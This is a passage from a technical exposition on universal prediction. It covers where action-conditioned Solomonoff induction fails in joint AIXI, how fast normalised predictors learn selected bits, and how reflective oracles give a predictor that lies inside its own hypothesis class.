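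The probability that M does not assign to the correct copy goes to the possibility that the history ends, not to the wrong bit. Lattimore and colleagues prove that M_norm, which rescales M to remove the possibility of an ending, does learn to predict the copies. A predictor that always guesses M's more probable bit therefore predicts every copy correctly from some point on.

The probability that M itself assigns to the correct copy also never falls below some positive constant. A machine that prints both copies of each symbol at once turns every program for ω1...ωn into a program for the history including the nth copy. M therefore assigns that history at least a fixed fraction of the probability it assigns to the history without the nth copy.

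Suppose M contains only two kinds of program at the end of one of the strings z. Some print both copies at once, and others delay the second copy. All of them have stopped producing new symbols. If delaying the copy takes three more bits of program, the delaying programs have one eighth of the weight of the others. M then gives the correct copy a probability of 8/9 and an ending 1/9. After the correct copy, only the programs that printed both copies remain, and none of them will print another action.

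At this point, M gives almost no probability to any next action. This much larger failure does not affect the percept forecasts, because action-conditioned M is given the next action. Joint AIXI is harmed only by the smaller probability that the sequence ends between an action and its percept.

### What this means for joint AIXI

The errors on the copies accumulate. If the probability of the correct copy is 8/9 at the end of each string, the product of the percept forecasts after 100 strings is below (8/9)^100, which is less than one in 100,000. Wyeth and Hutter state the general result for agents that, for some action sequences in the echo environment, the probability action-conditioned M gives to the whole run of correct percepts tends to zero.

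On these actions, action-conditioned M always gives probability zero to the environment echoing forever, even after a long record of correct copies. After any number of cycles, infinitely many forecasts below 1 − c are still to come, so the product of the remaining forecasts is also zero.

The environment mixture, by contrast, gives the whole run a probability of at least w, the weight of the echo environment, whatever the actions are. Wyeth and Hutter conclude that action-conditioned M does not dominate the environment mixture. Their example has no observations, and the echoed bit is the reward, so dominance fails even when the agent's reward depends only on its latest action.

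M's growing loss on the copies comes with a gain on the actions. Any lower semicomputable policy, paired with the echo environment, is one of M's hypotheses, so M's total log-loss on the history exceeds the policy's loss on the actions by at most a constant. Since M's loss on the copies alone grows without bound, its loss on the actions must fall below the policy's by an unbounded amount. This happens because M incurs, at the copy, part of the loss for continuing past an apparent ending, which leaves less loss for the next action. Joint AIXI can't use this gain because it replaces M's action forecasts with its own plan.

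Wyeth and Hutter conjecture that dominance also fails in the other direction. They reason that the two predictors update their weights on actions very differently, and that treating actions as evidence should sometimes improve the forecasts.

We can use the copying failure to confirm the conjecture for some versions of M. If we put one extra symbol in front of a bad echo history, the arbitrary bits become percepts, and the agent copies each of them in its next action. A version of M that ignores the extra symbol and predicts the rest as before still dominates every lower semicomputable semimeasure, so it is universal. Its percept forecasts are the original M's action forecasts, which outperform every lower semicomputable predictor of those bits by an unbounded factor. The environment mixture is such a predictor, so it does not dominate this version's percept forecasts.

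The argument does not settle the conjecture for every M. Bauwens's theorem about products does not settle it either, because the theorem does not determine which of M's two halves is out of reach.

### Which versions of M fail

Many functions qualify as the universal distribution, and some of them pass the copying test. Lattimore and colleagues define M by feeding coin flips to a universal machine, and their theorem holds for every universal machine of the usual kind. Wyeth and Hutter define M as a weighted mixture of hypotheses. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) prove in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* that the two definitions give the same class of functions, apart from the value for the empty string, so Lattimore and colleagues' theorem also applies to these mixtures.

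Bauwens and Kuznetsov use a wider definition, which allows any lower semicomputable semimeasure that dominates all the others. In a footnote, they say they think the failure holds for some choices of M under this definition but not for all.

Wood and colleagues had already shown that this class is strictly larger. For an M defined by a universal machine, the probability that the sequence ends after t symbols is always at least a constant times 2^(−K(t)), because a short program can run any other program and stop it after t symbols. A semimeasure in the wider class need not lose any probability at a given step. (These forced losses do not explain the copying failure. The numbers 2^(−K(t)) add up to at most 1, so they tend to zero.)

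A small change to M produces a version that passes the copying test. Whenever an echo history h is followed by an action a, the new version replaces M(ha) with M(ha0) + M(ha1), and it leaves all other values alone. This removes the probability that the sequence ends where a copy is due. The new function is still a lower semicomputable semimeasure, and it still dominates all the others because M(haa) was already at least a fixed fraction of M(ha). Its forecasts for the copies equal M_norm's, so they converge to 1. This confirms Bauwens and Kuznetsov's suspicion.

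Choosing a better M can make the forecasts converge, but it does not make action-conditioned M dominate the environment mixture. Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove that for every M in the wider class, even after normalisation, there are echo histories on which the errors for the copies tend to zero but have an infinite sum. The product of the percept forecasts therefore falls to zero, while the environment mixture gives the same percepts a probability of at least its fixed weight w.

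### Would an agent choose these actions?

By the theorem, bad action sequences exist. The proof constructs one by following M's approximation and choosing actions against it, as an adversary would. A real agent instead chooses its actions to get reward.

An agent with a computable policy, even a randomised one, gives the history a computable distribution, so it has probability zero of producing a sequence on which M's forecasts fail. Bauwens and Kuznetsov note the same about the sequences in their theorem.

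This argument does not cover joint AIXI, because nobody has shown that its actions follow a computable law. A machine with a halting oracle can construct the bad sequence, since the oracle can determine whether an estimate will ever pass a given threshold. The sequence is therefore limit computable, like the forecasts that joint AIXI uses. An agent at that level of computability could produce the sequence, but this gives no reason why it would.

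In Wyeth and Hutter's example, the agent has a reason not to produce a bad sequence. Pressing 1 gives a reward of 1 and pressing 0 gives nothing, so the best policy is to press 1 forever. This produces a computable history, which M predicts with finite total error. A bad sequence must contain infinitely many 0s, because otherwise it would be computable, so an agent that produced one would give up reward infinitely often.

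For a joint AIXI that maximizes only the next reward, we can rule this out. It values pressing 1 at M's probability for a correct copy of the 1, which always stays above some positive constant. Suppose the agent pressed 0 infinitely often. It values pressing 0 at M's probability that the environment will wrongly return a 1. On the steps where it presses 0, this probability tends to zero, since M_norm learns the copies. Eventually pressing 1 would have the higher value at every such step, so the agent would not have pressed 0. It therefore presses 0 only finitely often, its history is computable, and its forecasts converge.

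This proof does not extend to an agent that looks far ahead. Suppose M gives probability 1/2 to the history ending if the agent presses 1, and almost none if it presses 0. If the agent expects a further reward of 10 as long as the history continues, pressing 1 is worth 0.5 · (1 + 10), or 5.5, and pressing 0 is worth about 10. The agent therefore presses 0, although the history would not have ended if it had pressed 1. Its percept forecast is accurate, because M gave the 0 it receives a probability of nearly 1. M's false forecast was about the action the agent did not take, so the agent can lose reward through M's defect even if M's forecasts are accurate on every history the agent produces.

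Nobody has shown whether a far-sighted joint AIXI ever produces a bad sequence, and Wyeth and Hutter also leave open whether it learns to behave well in reasonable environments. They think the difficulty of proving anything about joint AIXI justifies Hutter's original decision to give AIXI a separate mixture of environments.

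## What the normalised predictor learns, and how fast

M fails the copying test only because it reserves some probability for the history ending. M_norm divides that probability among the symbols that could come next. After a string x, it gives the next bit b the probability

M_norm(b | x) = M(xb) / (M(x0) + M(x1)).

Suppose M assigns probability 0.60 to the correct copy, 0.01 to the wrong bit and 0.39 to the sequence ending. M_norm then assigns the correct copy 0.60/0.61, or about 0.98. Normalising helps because M assigns the wrong bit a much lower probability than the correct one. A proof that M_norm learns a rule must show that the ratio of these two probabilities always becomes small eventually.

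### The selected-bits theorem

Lattimore and colleagues consider a rule f that reads the sequence so far and either predicts the next bit or declines to. The rule must be total and computable, meaning that a program always halts with the answer "0", "1" or "no prediction". If f makes infinitely many predictions on some infinite sequence and all of them are right, then M_norm's probability for the bits f predicts tends to 1, whatever the other bits are.

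In the echo environment, f makes no prediction for the actions and predicts that each percept repeats the action before it. Another rule might predict only every hundredth bit, giving 1 if the previous 99 bits contain an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. M_norm does not need to be given the positions that follow the rule. If we always guess the bit to which M_norm assigns the higher probability, our guesses at those positions are all correct from some point on.

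The proof compares M with a smaller quantity, m. M(x) counts every program whose output begins with x, including those that print more. m(x) is the sum of 2^(−length) over the self-delimiting programs that print exactly x and halt. No self-delimiting program is the beginning of another. Up to a constant factor, m(x) equals 2^(−K(x)), and its values over all strings add up to at most 1. For a string of n zeros, M stays above a positive constant as n grows, because one short program prints zeros forever, but m tends to zero, because a program that halts after exactly n zeros has to specify n.

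Because f always returns a value, we can check each bit as a program prints it and stop the program the first time it breaks the rule. A program that breaks the rule then outputs a single string ending in the wrong bit. Any longer program that begins with this one breaks the rule at the same place, so we can discard it as a duplicate. The remaining programs are self-delimiting, so M's probability for a history followed by a rule-breaking bit is at most a constant times m of the same string. In effect, a program that breaks the rule at this point has to specify the whole history, including where it ends.

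Changing the last bit of a string changes K by at most a constant. M_norm's error at step n is therefore at most a constant times

m(ω1...ωn) / M(ω1...ωn),

where ω is the true sequence. A lemma completes the proof: along every infinite sequence, this ratio tends to zero.

Andreev and Kumok (2014) point out in *The sum 2^(KM(x)−K(x)) over all prefixes ...* that the ratio stays above a positive constant for strings of n zeros followed by a 1, so not every long string has a small ratio. This is consistent with the lemma because no infinite sequence begins with more than one of these strings.

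Steffen Lempp, Joseph Miller, Selwyn Ng and Dan Turetsky proved the lemma in 2010 but did not publish it. Lattimore and colleagues cited it as a private communication, and Bauwens and Kuznetsov found no public version. Bauwens and Kuznetsov now give a proof in a remark in their own paper. They show that for every γ > 1 the γ-th powers of the ratio m/M have a finite sum along any infinite sequence. The terms of this sum must therefore tend to zero, and the lemma follows.

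### Deterministic environments

A deterministic environment need not give a total rule, meaning one that always halts. Suppose the agent types in a program bit by bit, and the environment runs the program and returns the first bit it prints. If the program never prints anything, the environment returns nothing and the history ends. This environment is lower semicomputable, because we can find the next percept by waiting until some percept's probability rises above zero. But we can't turn it into a total rule, which would have to either recognise the programs that never print or correctly guess the first bit of all the others.

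Lattimore and colleagues have a second theorem for such cases, which requires the rule f to halt at every point of the actual sequence but lets it run forever on other strings. We can then only cut off a program after f has halted at every earlier point of the program's output. For programs that follow the actual history and then break the rule, f always halts at these points, so the rest of the proof is unchanged.

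Wyeth and Hutter apply this to agents. If an environment is deterministic and lower semicomputable, and the agent's actions keep the history infinite, the normalised action-conditioned M gives the actual percepts probabilities that tend to 1. To prove this, they write actions and percepts in binary and treat the percepts as the selected bits. The actions can come from any source, including joint AIXI or an adversary. In the example above, an agent could submit programs in an order that no program can reproduce, and M_norm would still learn to predict the results as long as each submitted program prints something.

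Like the environment mixture's guarantee, the theorem covers only the actions the agent takes. Suppose an agent in the echo environment has pressed 1 in every cycle so far and considers pressing 0. A program that specifies "1 for n cycles, then 0, correctly echoed" is hardly shorter than one that specifies "1 for n cycles, then 0, wrongly echoed". M_norm's error in predicting what follows the untried action therefore stays above a positive constant however large n becomes.

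### How fast the errors shrink

The errors on a computable sequence have a finite sum, bounded by the length of the sequence's description. Lattimore and colleagues asked whether the errors on selected bits have a similar bound that depends only on the complexity of the rule. No such bound exists, even when the rule is copying.

For copying, M_norm's error on the nth copy equals m(a1...an)/M(a1...an) up to constant factors. The ratio bounds the error from below as well as from above because any self-delimiting program for the actions a1...an can be converted into one that prints the history with the last copy wrong. Answering a question of Miller's, Andreev and Kumok proved that this ratio has an infinite sum along some sequences. One such sequence can even be chosen so that its nth symbol is 1 exactly when a certain computer search eventually finds the number n. So the total error can be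 infinite even when the actions are just a list of answers to halting questions.

Errors can shrink quite fast and still have an infinite sum. If the nth error is 1/n, the sum is about 14.4 after a million steps and keeps growing without limit, but the squares of the errors add up to about 1.64. Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove that if we raise M_norm's errors to any power γ above 1, their sum is always finite. The table gives the bounds for a rule with a k-bit program, leaving out constant factors.

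| Predictor and rule | What we add up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| M_norm, any rule that a program can check on every string | γ-th powers of all errors, γ > 1 | at most k^(2γ) · 2^(γk) |
| The same | errors in the first N steps | at most k² · 2^k · (log N)² · (log log N)² |
| M_norm, copying, with the worst actions | errors in the first N steps | at least log N / log log N for infinitely many N |
| M_norm, classification within a fixed time bound | γ-th powers of all errors, γ > 1 | at most k^(1+γ) · (log k)^(2γ) |
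| Environment mixture, any deterministic environment | all errors | at most k · ln 2, plus a constant |

A bound on the sum of squared errors also limits how often the predictor makes a large error. If the sum is at most S, then there are at most 100 · S errors above 0.1, and at most 4 · S steps at which the predictor gives the wrong bit a probability of one half or more.

For a 100-bit rule and γ = 2, the general upper bound is about 10^68 and the upper bound for classification is about two billion, each multiplied by an unknown constant. The environment mixture's unsquared errors add up to at most about 69 plus a constant. M_norm may do much better than the general bound, and Bauwens and Kuznetsov do not know whether the exponential dependence on k is necessary.

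### Weights against flow

The proofs of these rates use a game that Andreev and Kumok devised on the tree of all finite binary strings. Alice places weights on strings. She may raise a weight but never lower it, and her weights may add up to at most 1. Bob sends one unit of flow down the tree from the empty string. At each string he can pass flow on to the two strings that extend it by one bit, or hold some back for later, but he can't recall flow he has sent. If w(x) is Alice's weight on x and B(x) is the flow that reaches x, Alice tries to find a branch along which the ratios w(x)/B(x) add up to more than a target s.

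In the application to prediction, w(x) is M's probability that the sequence follows the rule up to x and then breaks it. Bob's flow is a semimeasure that always obeys the rule. If Bob has a computable winning strategy, his flow is one of M's hypotheses, with weight about 2^(−K(f)). M_norm's error after x is then at most about 2^(K(f)) · w(x)/B(x).

The general bound contains an exponential because the inverse of the true hypothesis's weight multiplies every error. In Solomonoff's theorem, the forecasts multiply to give M's probability for the whole string, so the weight enters only once, through its logarithm. Here the forecasts do not multiply to give such a probability, so the weight does not reduce to a single logarithmic term.

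A winning strategy for Alice gives a lower bound on M_norm's errors. She plays against M, with M's rising approximations as Bob's flow. Her weights define a lower semicomputable semimeasure, which M dominates, so the errors are at least a fixed fraction of the ratios she achieves.

Alice can beat the target s = 1 in two moves. She starts by putting a weight of 1/4 on the string 0 and another 1/4 on the string 00. To keep the sum at 00 from exceeding 1, Bob needs

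(1/4)/B(0) + (1/4)/B(00) ≤ 1.

Since B(00) cannot exceed B(0), he must send at least 1/2 to the string 0.

| Bob's reply | Alice's second move | Why Alice wins |
|---|---|---|
| Sends more than 1/2 to 0 | weight 1/2 on the string 1 | less than 1/2 of the flow is left for 1, so the ratio there exceeds 1 |
| Sends exactly 1/2 to 0 and all of it on to 00 | weight 1/2 on the string 01 | at most 1/2 can ever reach 01, so the ratio there is at least 1, and the string 0 adds at least 1/4 |

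Bob would have won if he had known Alice's second move. Against a weight on 1, he could have sent 1/2 to 00 and 1/2 to 1. Against a weight on 01, he could have sent everything to 0, then 1/3 to 00 and 2/3 to 01. In both cases every branch has a sum of at most 1. Andreev and Kumok show that if Alice announces her weights in advance, Bob can always win by splitting the flow at each string in proportion to the total weight in each direction. He loses because Alice, like a program approximating M from below, reveals her weights gradually.

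To reach higher sums, Alice applies the same method to whole strategies instead of single weights. She puts a small weight on 0 and plays a series of smaller games further along that branch. If Bob sends too much flow to 0, she puts her remaining weight on the other branch. This threat forces him to keep the flow to 0 low for a while, so the small weight there counts for more than its size. Each repetition gains less than the last. In Bauwens and Kuznetsov's version, going from a sum of s to s + 1 takes on the order of 2^(4s) repetitions, and each one makes the strings longer. A sum of s therefore needs strings of a length exponential in s, so the total error grows roughly as the logarithm of the length. The division by log log N in the table comes from playing infinitely many such games one after another with a total weight of 1.

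Bob can still prevent the ratios from being large too often. For each positive integer i, he lets the ratio exceed 2^(−i) at fewer than i(i+1) · 2^i points of any branch. For i = 3, this means fewer than 96 points with a ratio above 1/8. Whenever a branch reaches 96 such points, he sends just enough extra flow down it to lower one of the ratios to 1/8.

This uses little of Bob's flow, because the same flow passes through all 96 points. One unit of flow balances 1/8 of a unit of weight at each point, so it balances 12 units in total. Alice has only one unit of weight, so Bob uses at most 1/12 of his flow on i = 3. He uses at most 1/2 on i = 1 and at most 1/6 on i = 2. The series 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/12 + ... sums to 1, so he never runs out.

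We can now see why γ = 1 is the dividing line. The ratios between 2^(−i) and 2^(1−i) contribute at most i(i+1) · 2^i · 2^(γ(1−i)) to the sum of γ-th powers. For γ = 2, these bounds are 4, 6, 6, 5 and so on, and they add up to 32. For γ = 1, they are 4, 12, 24, 40 and so on, and their sum is infinite. At most three ratios on a branch can exceed 1, and a small change to Bob's flow keeps them from exceeding 2. If Alice's weights are the values of m, the same strategy proves the lemma that Lattimore and colleagues needed.

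The better bound for classification comes from playing one game for many rules at once. Bauwens and Kuznetsov give the example of telling black-and-white films from colour films. A short program can probably do this, but any realistic law that generates films would be very complicated, so a bound that includes the complexity of the films would be useless. Suppose a program of fewer than k bits computes the correct label within a known time bound. Bob can then list all classifiers of this kind, because he can give up on any program that exceeds the time bound.

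At each input, Bob starts from the label that most of the remaining classifiers give. Whenever the true label differs, this surprise rules out at least half of the remaining classifiers. With seven classifiers, at most three are left after the first surprise and one after the second. Since there are fewer than 2^k classifiers, there are fewer than k surprises, and between surprises Bob can use a single strategy for the whole group. Describing his combined flow requires only the approximate size of k, not which classifier is right, so its weight in M is about 1/(log k)² instead of 2^(−k).

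The method requires all candidate rules to predict at the same positions. Deterministic environments meet this requirement because a percept follows every action, but general rules may not, since one may decline to predict where another predicts. The argument therefore also works for an environment whose one-bit percepts depend on the whole history, provided a program can compute them within a fixed time bound.

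### Whether the sun will always rise

After N zeros in a row, M's probability that the zeros will continue forever tends to 1 as N grows. Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that this can fail when only the even bits are always 0 and the odd bits are arbitrary. M_norm's probability that the next even bit is 0 still tends to 1. The probability that all later even bits are 0, given the odd bits as they arrive, is the product of these one-step probabilities. If the errors have an infinite sum, this product is zero, however many zeros have already appeared. The theorem on copying also has a version for this rule, so the sum is infinite for some sequences of odd bits.

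Laplace's rule has the same defect. Its errors over N successes in a row sum to about ln N, which is not much more than the log N / log log N that M_norm's errors can reach.

Bauwens and Kuznetsov illustrate the result with two people who watch the sun rise every morning. The first has seen only sunrises and some random data. The second also owns a black box that produces new information each day, with no known connection to the sun. Both become more and more confident that the sun will rise tomorrow, and after enough time neither ever panics. But the first also comes to believe that it will always rise, while the second may remain certain that one day it will not.

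They add several reservations. The probability is zero only if the second person takes each of the box's outputs as given. Someone who does not yet know the future outputs would average over the possibilities, and could expect the sunrises to continue unless they were pessimistic enough to expect the worst outputs. No program can produce a box with this effect, and any computable random process has probability zero of producing one. Finally, since everyone knows which bits are to be predicted, one should use a predictor that takes the other bits as inputs, such as the environment mixture, which avoids the problem. But they note that a person may want consistent probabilities for several catastrophes defined on overlapping parts of the data, which a predictor with fixed inputs cannot provide.

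The first reservation is weaker for joint AIXI, which takes its planned actions as given. If it planned a bad action sequence in the echo environment, it would be certain that the environment would eventually stop echoing, even with a normalised predictor and a perfect record so far. This need not affect its choices much if it looks only a fixed number of steps ahead, because the product of any fixed number of forecasts along the actual history tends to 1, but that limit does not protect an agent that cares about the whole future.

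### Rules that may not answer, and random environments

The theorems above require the rule to signal when it makes no prediction, which some rules cannot do. For example, let the nth bit of a sequence be 1 if program n halts and 0 otherwise, and let the rule run program n and predict a 1 if that program halts. Every prediction of this rule is correct. But where the bit is 0, the rule runs forever, so we never learn that it makes no prediction there. We then cannot tell where a program's output first breaks the rule, and the proof fails.

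Lattimore and colleagues suspect the theorem is false for such rules but left the question open. On this sequence M_norm does well on average, since its total loss on the first n halting bits is only about log₂ n bits, but this does not show that its forecasts converge at the positions where the bit is 1. Bauwens and Kuznetsov's general bounds do not help either, since they require a program that decides whether any given string obeys the rule.

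Random environments are a more serious gap, since most environments an agent might meet are at least partly random. The forum post *Two Questions about Solomonoff Induction* asks about a simple case in which the odd bits are tosses of a fair coin, and an adversary who has seen all the earlier bits chooses the even ones in a non-computable way. It asks whether the forecasts for the coin will converge to 1/2.

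The proof for deterministic rules does not extend to random ones. In a deterministic environment, one wrong percept prediction eliminates a hypothesis, however well it predicts the actions, but no single outcome refutes a random rule. Suppose the environment returns a 1 with probability 0.9. A hypothesis that assigns it probability 0.8 loses only about 0.05 bits per percept on average compared with the truth, and it could make up for this by predicting the actions slightly better. As in the copying test, M may contain no hypothesis that combines the same action forecasts with the right percept forecasts.

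Wyeth and Hutter think the positive result is unlikely to extend to random environments, though they have no counterexample. Most recently, *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) proves the result for random environments, but for a different predictor, whose hypotheses can use the predictor's own forecasts, so the question remains open for M_norm.

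## Reflective oracles: hypotheses that can include the predictor itself

To learn a random environment among arbitrary actions, a predictor needs a hypothesis that gives the same forecasts as the predictor for the actions and uses the correct rule for the percepts. M's class might not contain such a hypothesis, because M's forecasts are harder to compute than the hypotheses in the class. We need a class that contains its own best predictor and whose members can use that predictor's forecasts.

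### Why a stronger oracle does not help

We could let the hypotheses use a halting oracle. A program with this oracle can compute M's forecasts to any accuracy, so the larger class contains agents that act on them. But we then need a predictor for the larger class. Kusum describes the pattern for any ordinary oracle A, meaning one that always gives the same answer to the same question. No program with A can compute the forecasts of the best predictor over all semimeasures that such programs can approximate from below. A program can compute them with the next oracle up, which answers halting questions about programs that use A. If the hypotheses may use that oracle too, the best predictor again lies one level above them.

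A predictor needs an oracle to avoid getting stuck on hypotheses that run forever. *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) considers a simple one that reports the next bit of any program, including programs that use the same oracle, and may report either bit if the program never halts. But a program could query this oracle for its own output and return the opposite. The program would always halt, and whichever bit the oracle reported would be wrong, so no such oracle can exist.

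### Queries and answers

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids the contradiction by letting the oracle answer some queries at random. In the paper's definition, a query consists of a program T and a threshold p, and the question is whether T outputs 1 with probability above p. T can use random bits and call the same oracle. For prediction, the query also includes the history x that T receives as input.

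An oracle is reflective if it follows these rules for every query (T, x, p):

- If T outputs 1 on x with probability greater than p, the answer is always yes.
- If T outputs 0 on x with probability greater than 1 − p, the answer is always no.
- In all other cases the oracle may give either answer, or choose at random.

If T always halts, the last rule applies only when T outputs 1 with probability exactly p. The oracle randomizes each call independently, so it may give different answers to the same question.

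Now suppose T asks the oracle whether T outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Let r be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so that T outputs 1 with probability 1 − r. If r were below 1/2, T would output 1 with probability above 1/2, so the oracle would always have to answer yes and r would be 1, a contradiction. If r were above 1/2, the oracle would always have to answer no and r would be 0, again a contradiction. The only consistent value is therefore r = 1/2, which means the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability and T outputs 1 half the time.

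Other programs that ask about themselves give different results.

| What the program does | Consistent probabilities of a yes | Probability that the program outputs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Asks with p = 1/2, does the opposite | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Asks with p = 0.3, does the opposite | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Asks with p = 1/2, repeats the answer | 0, 1/2 or 1 | the same as the probability of a yes |

A graph shows why consistent answers exist. For the first program, the probability of outputting 1 is a straight line that falls from 1 to 0 as r rises from 0 to 1. The oracle's rule is a step, with r = 0 when that probability is below 1/2 and r = 1 when it is above. At exactly 1/2, r can take any value, so a segment joins the two parts of the step. The line crosses this segment at r = 1/2. If the oracle could never answer at random, the segment would be missing and the line would pass through the gap without meeting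 the step.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano use an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to prove that a consistent choice exists for all queries at once. They also give a more elementary proof for a finite list of queries that refer only to one another and make a limited number of calls. They construct a game in which every Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies from which no single player gains by deviating, gives consistent answers. The game for the first program in the table has three players.

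### Completing semimeasures

A reflective oracle also removes the problem of programs that never halt. Suppose that after some history a program outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.3, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer yes for thresholds below 0.5 and no for thresholds above 0.7. In the version that Kusum and Wyeth and colleagues use, the answers must change from yes to no at a single point q between 0.5 and 0.7. We can treat q as the probability of a 1 and 1 − q as the probability of a 0.

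The result is the completion of the program's semimeasure. It is a proper probability measure that never gives a string less probability than the program does. Normalisation would give 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, but the oracle may assign any value in the range.

A program can find q with a binary search. It queries the oracle with a threshold of 1/2, then 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and so on. Ten queries determine q to within a thousandth. If a threshold equals q, the oracle's answer may be random, but the search still converges to q. The search never runs the program that its queries are about, so it cannot get stuck.

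Sampling a bit is just as easy. The sampler queries the oracle at the current threshold and tosses a coin. On heads it outputs the oracle's answer (1 for yes, 0 for no), and on tails it moves to the next threshold of the search. With q = 0.7, the first answer, at 0.5, is yes and adds 0.5 to the probability of a 1. The second, at 0.75, is no and adds 0.25 to the probability of a 0. The third, at 0.625, is yes and adds 0.125 to the probability of a 1. Continuing the search, the contributions to a 1 add up to 0.7, and the sampler needs two tosses on average.

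Let the reflective class be the completions of all programs that use a given reflective oracle O. Every such program yields a measure, so we can list the class by listing the programs. We could not list the computable measures this way. The reflective class includes all of them.

### A predictor inside its own class

We would again like to predict this class with a weighted mixture, Σ w_ν · ν(x), using weights such as 2^(−K(ν)). With the oracle, a program can approximate the mixture from below. But a forecast is a ratio of two mixture values, and as we saw, such ratios can be impossible to approximate from below.

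Wyeth and colleagues solve this with a program Q that refers to its own completion, π_Q. (A standard theorem of computability theory lets a program use its own source code.) After history x, Q outputs the bit b with probability

[Σ w_ν · ν(xb)] / π_Q(x).

Q can approximate the numerator from below. It can find the denominator to any accuracy by asking the oracle about itself on shorter histories. The ratio is therefore a quantity that Q can approximate from below, and a program can sample from such probabilities. Completion never lowers a probability, so

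π_Q(xb) ≥ π_Q(x) · [Σ w_ν · ν(xb)] / π_Q(x) = Σ w_ν · ν(xb).

The measure π_Q belongs to the reflective class and dominates every member of it. Following Kusum, we write it as ξ^O and call it the reflective predictor. Solomonoff's theorem still applies, so if the data come from a source in the class, ξ^O's forecasts converge to the true probabilities with finite total squared error.

The same construction works if we replace the mixture in the numerator with M. This gives a measure in the class that is at least as large as M on every string. The reflective predictor therefore dominates M too, and its total log-loss on any sequence exceeds M's by at most a constant.

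Since ξ^O is in the class, other members can contain it. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor give the example of an environment that always outputs the bit to which the reflective predictor assigns a lower probability. The environment queries the oracle on whether the forecast for a 1 is above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. When the forecast differs from 1/2, the next bit is certain but the predictor gave it a probability below 1/2, so its log loss on that step is more than one bit. Dominance limits the expected total of such losses. If the environment takes 100 bits to describe, the forecast can differ from 1/2 on at most about 100 steps on average, plus a constant.

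From some point on, the forecast is therefore exactly 1/2. The oracle may then answer at random, and the probability of each answer also tends to 1/2, so 1/2 is the correct forecast here. M_norm's forecasts also tended to 1/2 against the contrary agent, but that agent was deterministic and M_norm never learned its law. Wyeth and colleagues explain that forecasts can balance this precisely because the mixture includes programs that sometimes run forever, and the way the oracle completes them affects the exact forecasts.

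### Best actions, including ties

An agent can plan with a mixture of environments that use the oracle, and its best actions are again computable with the oracle. If the discounting is computable, a program can estimate the value of each action to any accuracy, because rewards beyond a distant horizon add at most a small, known amount. As with AIXI, the difficulty is choosing between actions whose values may be equal.

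Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, let the oracle make the choice. They construct a program that outputs 1 with probability

(value of left − value of right + 1)/2,

and the agent asks whether this probability is above 1/2. If left is worth 0.51 and right is worth 0.50, the probability is 0.505, so the oracle must answer yes and the agent goes left. If the values are equal, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle may give either answer, but then either action is optimal. The agent never needs to find out whether there is a tie. With more than two actions, it compares each new action with the best one so far.

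The resulting policy is exactly optimal under the agent's mixture, and a program with the oracle can carry it out. An environment in the class can therefore contain such agents.

### Approximating a reflective oracle

The fixed-point proof shows that a reflective oracle exists but gives no way to find one. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein prove that at least one reflective oracle is limit computable. Their procedure lists all queries and, at stage k, considers tables that assign answer probabilities to the first k queries, with each probability a multiple of 2^(−k). It runs the programs in these queries for k steps, using the table for their oracle calls, and rejects the table if an answer already breaks the rules. For example, if a program outputs 1 with probability above 0.6 within k steps, the table must answer yes at the threshold 0.6.

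If a table passes, the procedure searches for a more precise table that extends it to one more query. If there is none, it goes back and tries a different table. Some chain of tables passes at every stage, because rounding the answers of a true reflective oracle produces one. Each stage has only finitely many tables, so the procedure returns to any stage only finitely often. Its answers therefore converge, and their limits form a reflective oracle.

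With such an oracle, the forecasts of ξ^O and the optimal policies above are also limit computable. Leike and Hutter could prove this for AIXI only after allowing a small error ε.

Limit computability has little practical use here, because we never know when an answer has settled, and the search already has about 10^30 possible tables at stage 10. The answers at a finite stage may also be inconsistent, since another program could run the same procedure up to that stage and contradict its results.

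No reflective oracle is computable. If one were, a program could estimate, to within 1/3, the probability that the oracle answers yes when asked whether that same program outputs 1 with probability above 1/2. The program could then output 0 if the estimate is above 1/2, and 1 otherwise. Because the program is deterministic, a reflective oracle would have to answer correctly with certainty. The estimate would therefore be accurate enough to distinguish yes from no, and the program's output would make the oracle's answer wrong, which is a contradiction.

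A similar argument shows that no program can use a limit-computable reflective oracle to solve the halting problem. If one could, it could also compute anything limit computable, because a halting oracle is enough for that. This would include the reflective oracle's own answer probabilities, which leads to the same contradiction.

### Hypotheses that revise some of the forecasts

Kusum studies sequences that follow a rule only at some positions, using the fact that ξ^O is in its own class. She first proves that if a program can compute a measure from the forecasts of a member of the class, that measure is also in the class. So if we revise some of ξ^O's forecasts by a computable rule and keep the others, ξ^O dominates the resulting measure. If a k-bit program describes the revision, the total log-loss of ξ^O exceeds that of the revised predictor by at most (k + C) · ln 2 on every sequence,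 where C is a constant.

In the echo environment, let the revised predictor keep the forecasts of ξ^O for the actions and predict every copy with certainty. On a true echo history, both predictors have the same loss on the actions, whatever the actions are. The revised predictor has no loss on the copies, so the entire difference in loss comes from ξ^O's forecasts for the copies:

Σ −ln ξ^O(correct copy, given the history) ≤ (k + C) · ln 2.

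The error on each copy is at most the corresponding term, so the errors have a finite sum. M_norm's forecasts for the copies also converge to 1, but on some action sequences its errors have an infinite sum.

The same bound holds for any deterministic rule that a program can check on every string. Completion extends the bound to rules that halt along the actual history but may run forever on others, because the oracle fills in the missing forecasts. The predictor also avoids the sunrise problem. Since the sum is finite, the product of all remaining forecasts for the selected bits tends to 1, even if we take the other bits as given. After a long record of correct copies, the predictor is therefore confident that the copying will never fail.

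This also fixes action-conditioned prediction. Let ν be any environment whose forecasts are computable with the oracle. We can combine ν with ξ^O's own forecasts for the actions, and ξ^O dominates this combination. Dividing both by the same action forecasts shows that action-conditioned ξ^O dominates ν for every sequence of actions. Action-conditioned M lacks this property even for the echo environment.

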